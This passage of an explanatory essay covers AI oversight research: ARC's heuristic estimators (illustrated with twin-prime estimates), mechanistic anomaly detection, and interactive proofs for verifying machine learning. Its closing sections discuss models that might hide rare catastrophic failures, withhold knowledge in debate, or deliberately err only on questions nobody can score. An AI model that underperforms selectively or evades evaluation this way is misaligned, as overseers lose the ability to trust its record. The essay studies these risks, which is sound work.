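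Some knowledge may also be hard to put into words. Barnes doubts that text could efficiently convey everything a vision model knows about images, and finds it even less clear how to explain protein folding to a person. She suggests that Z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People could then use the parts without knowing how they work. But the AI might label a snow detector as a husky detector, and it might fit the training photographs as well as a real husky detector would. People would have to notice that it does not respond to ears, tails or fur.

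Christiano later became less hopeful about the library. In comments on his own post, he wrote that Z would probably have to be about as large as the network and look a lot like its weights. He thought finding a form of it that people could reason with might be "just a reframing of the original problem". Irving came to a similar view in 2022. If they are right, the method depends on whether people can understand the inside of a neural network, the same obstacle that debate about a model's own workings faced.

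### Estimates that an opponent can revise

Mathematicians often have good reason to believe a statement long before anyone proves it. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) studied one kind of reasoning behind such beliefs. If we know the chances of two events but nothing about how they are related, we can estimate the chance that both happen by multiplying the two chances. We then revise the estimate if someone shows us a connection. Terence Tao stated much the same principle in 2012.

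Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. About one in ln x numbers near x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one million, that is about one in 14. If we assume that "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, about one in 190 numbers near one million should begin a twin pair. Adding up these chances for all numbers below a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

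An opponent can object that the two events are related. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. The judge can check this in a moment, and the estimate rises to 12,500. Alice, or another objector, can then point out a connection that works the other way. Under independence, both numbers would escape being multiples of 3 four times in nine. In fact they do so only one time in three, which lowers the estimate by a quarter. Other primes require smaller corrections:

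| Connection taken into account | Estimated twin primes below one million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,250 |
| Both numbers are odd | 12,500 |
| Multiples of 3 | 9,370 |
| Multiples of 5 | 8,780 |
| Multiples of 7 | 8,540 |
| Multiples of all larger primes | 8,250 |

The true number is 8,169. The final estimate is within 1% of it, and no step required a proof about twin primes.

The same reasoning can fail completely. For pairs that differ by one, the first estimate is again 6,250. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair of primes. Christiano and colleagues stress that nothing in the original estimate reveals this problem. Its probabilities account for chance but not for an unnoticed connection.

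An error can also be much harder to find. Under the presumption of independence, it is practically certain that two cubes of positive whole numbers add up to a third somewhere, with about three solutions expected among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which should happen by chance only about 5% of the time. The algebraic explanation is that any large solution would have to come from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all. This argument moves the estimated probability of a solution from 100% to zero. An opponent who knew only the search result could only raise a suspicion that the estimate was wrong.

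In a debate, then, the judge has to check each connection the debaters point out and decide how much it should change the estimate. Christiano and colleagues would like to replace the second step with a fixed rule, which they call a heuristic estimator. It would take a claim and a set of arguments and return a best guess, much as an aggregator combines the answers to sub-claims. Its guess should not change if someone repeats an argument or adds an irrelevant one, and it should accept valid proofs. They list six such properties, and in 2022 they knew of no estimator that had them all.

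Even a perfect estimator could not prevent debaters from choosing their arguments selectively. Suppose the answer is the sum of 100 hidden numbers, of which 40 are +1 and 60 are −1, so the true sum is −20. With no information, the best estimate is zero. A debater who proves that 20 particular numbers are +1 moves the estimate to +20, and every step is valid. If the opponent then reveals 20 of the numbers that are −1, the estimate returns to zero, which is still wrong. The judge faced the same tie after seeing the best twenty passages on each side. Christiano and colleagues accept that someone who searches for misleading arguments of this kind will usually find them.

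### From prime numbers to neural networks

Christiano and colleagues did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wants to apply it to AI models. A neural network is a very long calculation, and its developer may want to know how often it would do something catastrophic. Testing it on random inputs is a poor way to find out if the behaviour is extremely rare. A heuristic argument might provide an estimate from the network's weights, even if no one has seen the behaviour.

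*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) continued the project under the name "deductive estimation". In a separate paper, ARC sought a law of iterated expectations for heuristic estimators. Roughly, under this law, an estimator should not be able to predict which way the next argument will move it. In a 2025 ARC post, one of its researchers called that year's theoretical progress the fastest they had seen since 2022.

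Much of the recent work concerns what ARC calls the matching sampling principle. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents it as a conjecture that a "mechanistic" method, which works from the structure of the calculation, should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, and at least as well. A mechanistic method never assumes that the cases it hasn't examined resemble the ones it has.

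*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) explains the difference using the question of what share of the whole numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup> (roughly a billion) have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 do, sampling gives an estimate of 52%. The mechanistic method starts from the presumption that the numbers behave like independent coin flips. Under that presumption, the 1,000 results are no evidence about the rest, so the estimate stays almost exactly at 50%. If the presumption is right, sampling will typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points, and the mechanistic estimate by about 0.0015 percentage points. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the primes are distributed, implies that the imbalance between even and odd is about as small as coin flips would make it.

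By 2026, ARC had an algorithm that estimates the average output of one simple kind of neural network more efficiently than sampling does. It works on average over networks with random weights. ARC has also started a public contest to improve such algorithms.

However, everything a trained network has learned lies in how its weights differ from random ones. An estimator for trained networks would need a description of that structure. According to the 2026 post, ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. ARC wants to record the structure as training adds it, because there may be no practical way to find it in a finished network.

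For checking knowledge learned from examples, the most useful tool would be a way to tell whether a model reached an answer by its usual method. When a network bases a diagnosis on an unfamiliar pattern, the evidence for that diagnosis is the network's success with earlier patients. That success supports the new diagnosis only if the network is still doing whatever made it succeed. ARC calls this kind of check mechanistic anomaly detection. According to the same post, nobody has yet turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside.

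### Judging the learner by its record

The simplest way to check a diagnosis network is to test it on patients whose outcomes are known. If it is right about 300 patients chosen at random, its error rate is probably below 1%, because a network that erred 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of getting all 300 right. The judge needs to know what happened to the patients but not how the network works. The test requires no more patients for a huge network than for a simple rule.

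It is harder to find out whether the network is as good as it could be. If it misdiagnoses 10% of patients, the disease may be hard to detect, or the network may be giving worse answers than it could. To rule out a better method, the judge might have to learn to diagnose the disease from scratch, which could take far more data than testing the network.

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff, 2021) studies a verifier that has some random labelled cases and can question a learner that might lie. The learner has more data or better access to it. The verifier must either end up with a rule that is nearly the best in an agreed family of rules or reject.

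A simplified example shows how the learner can help. Suppose the agreed family contains every rule of the form "the patient is ill if a blood marker is above a cutoff". The learner offers a cutoff that is wrong for 10% of patients and says that no other cutoff does better. As evidence, it makes two claims:

- 10% of all patients are ill and have a marker below 40.
- 10% of all patients are healthy and have a marker above 40.

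A cutoff of 40 or less wrongly labels all the healthy patients in the second group as ill, and a cutoff of 40 or more misses all the ill patients in the first group. So every cutoff is wrong for at least 10% of patients. The verifier can check both percentages, and the error rate of the offered rule, on several hundred random patients without searching for the best cutoff.

Finding a single cutoff is easy anyway, so verification saves data mainly when a rule has many separate parts. For a family of rules with d cutoffs, the data needed to learn a rule grows in proportion to d, but the data needed to verify one grows only as about √d. With 10,000 cutoffs, the verifier would need on the order of a hundredth of the learner's data, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For another family of rules, the learner has to choose particular cases and ask for their labels, while the verifier can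 use randomly chosen labelled cases.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a family for which verification takes as much data as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. All their results concern families with a known mathematical structure, which lets the learner prove that nothing better exists. Nobody has a comparable description of everything a large language model might have learned.

A debate could use a cruder check, in which Bob wins if he produces a rule that makes clearly fewer errors than Alice's on new cases. The judge would only have to count the errors. But if Bob fails, the judge learns only that he did not produce a better rule. If he is a copy of Alice, he may be holding back the same knowledge.

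### Questions that nobody can score

All these tests rely on their cases being similar to those the model will be used on later. A network that diagnoses patients well at one hospital may do worse at another with different scanners, but someone can discover this by testing it there. But no test can include questions whose right answers nobody can ever find out.

A good record also doesn't show whether a model reports what a text means or gives whatever translation its reviewers would accept. Both kinds of model score equally well on texts with trusted translations, no matter how many are tested, and their translations may differ only for texts that nobody else can read.

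A model can also fail too rarely for testers to notice. In the discussion of Christiano's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, imagined a model that gives a catastrophic answer at random with a very small probability. If that probability is 1 in 10,000 for each answer, the model has about a 90% chance of passing a check of 1,000 answers and about a 63% chance of giving at least one catastrophic answer in the next 10,000. Christiano agreed that his method guarantees only good average quality and that developers need another way to handle failures this rare.

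The failures may not be random either. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a sufficiently advanced model could choose where they occur. A model that knew which questions people could score might answer all of those correctly and make errors only on the others.

A developer can make that harder by obtaining answers to a few of the difficult questions, chosen at random after the model has responded. An answer might come from an expensive experiment, a long expert review or waiting to see whether a forecast comes true. The model could not tell in advance which answers the developer would check, so its record on the sample would be evidence about the rest. This works for a forecast of next year's prices or a prediction about a new drug, but not for the meaning of a text that no one has been able to read for centuries.
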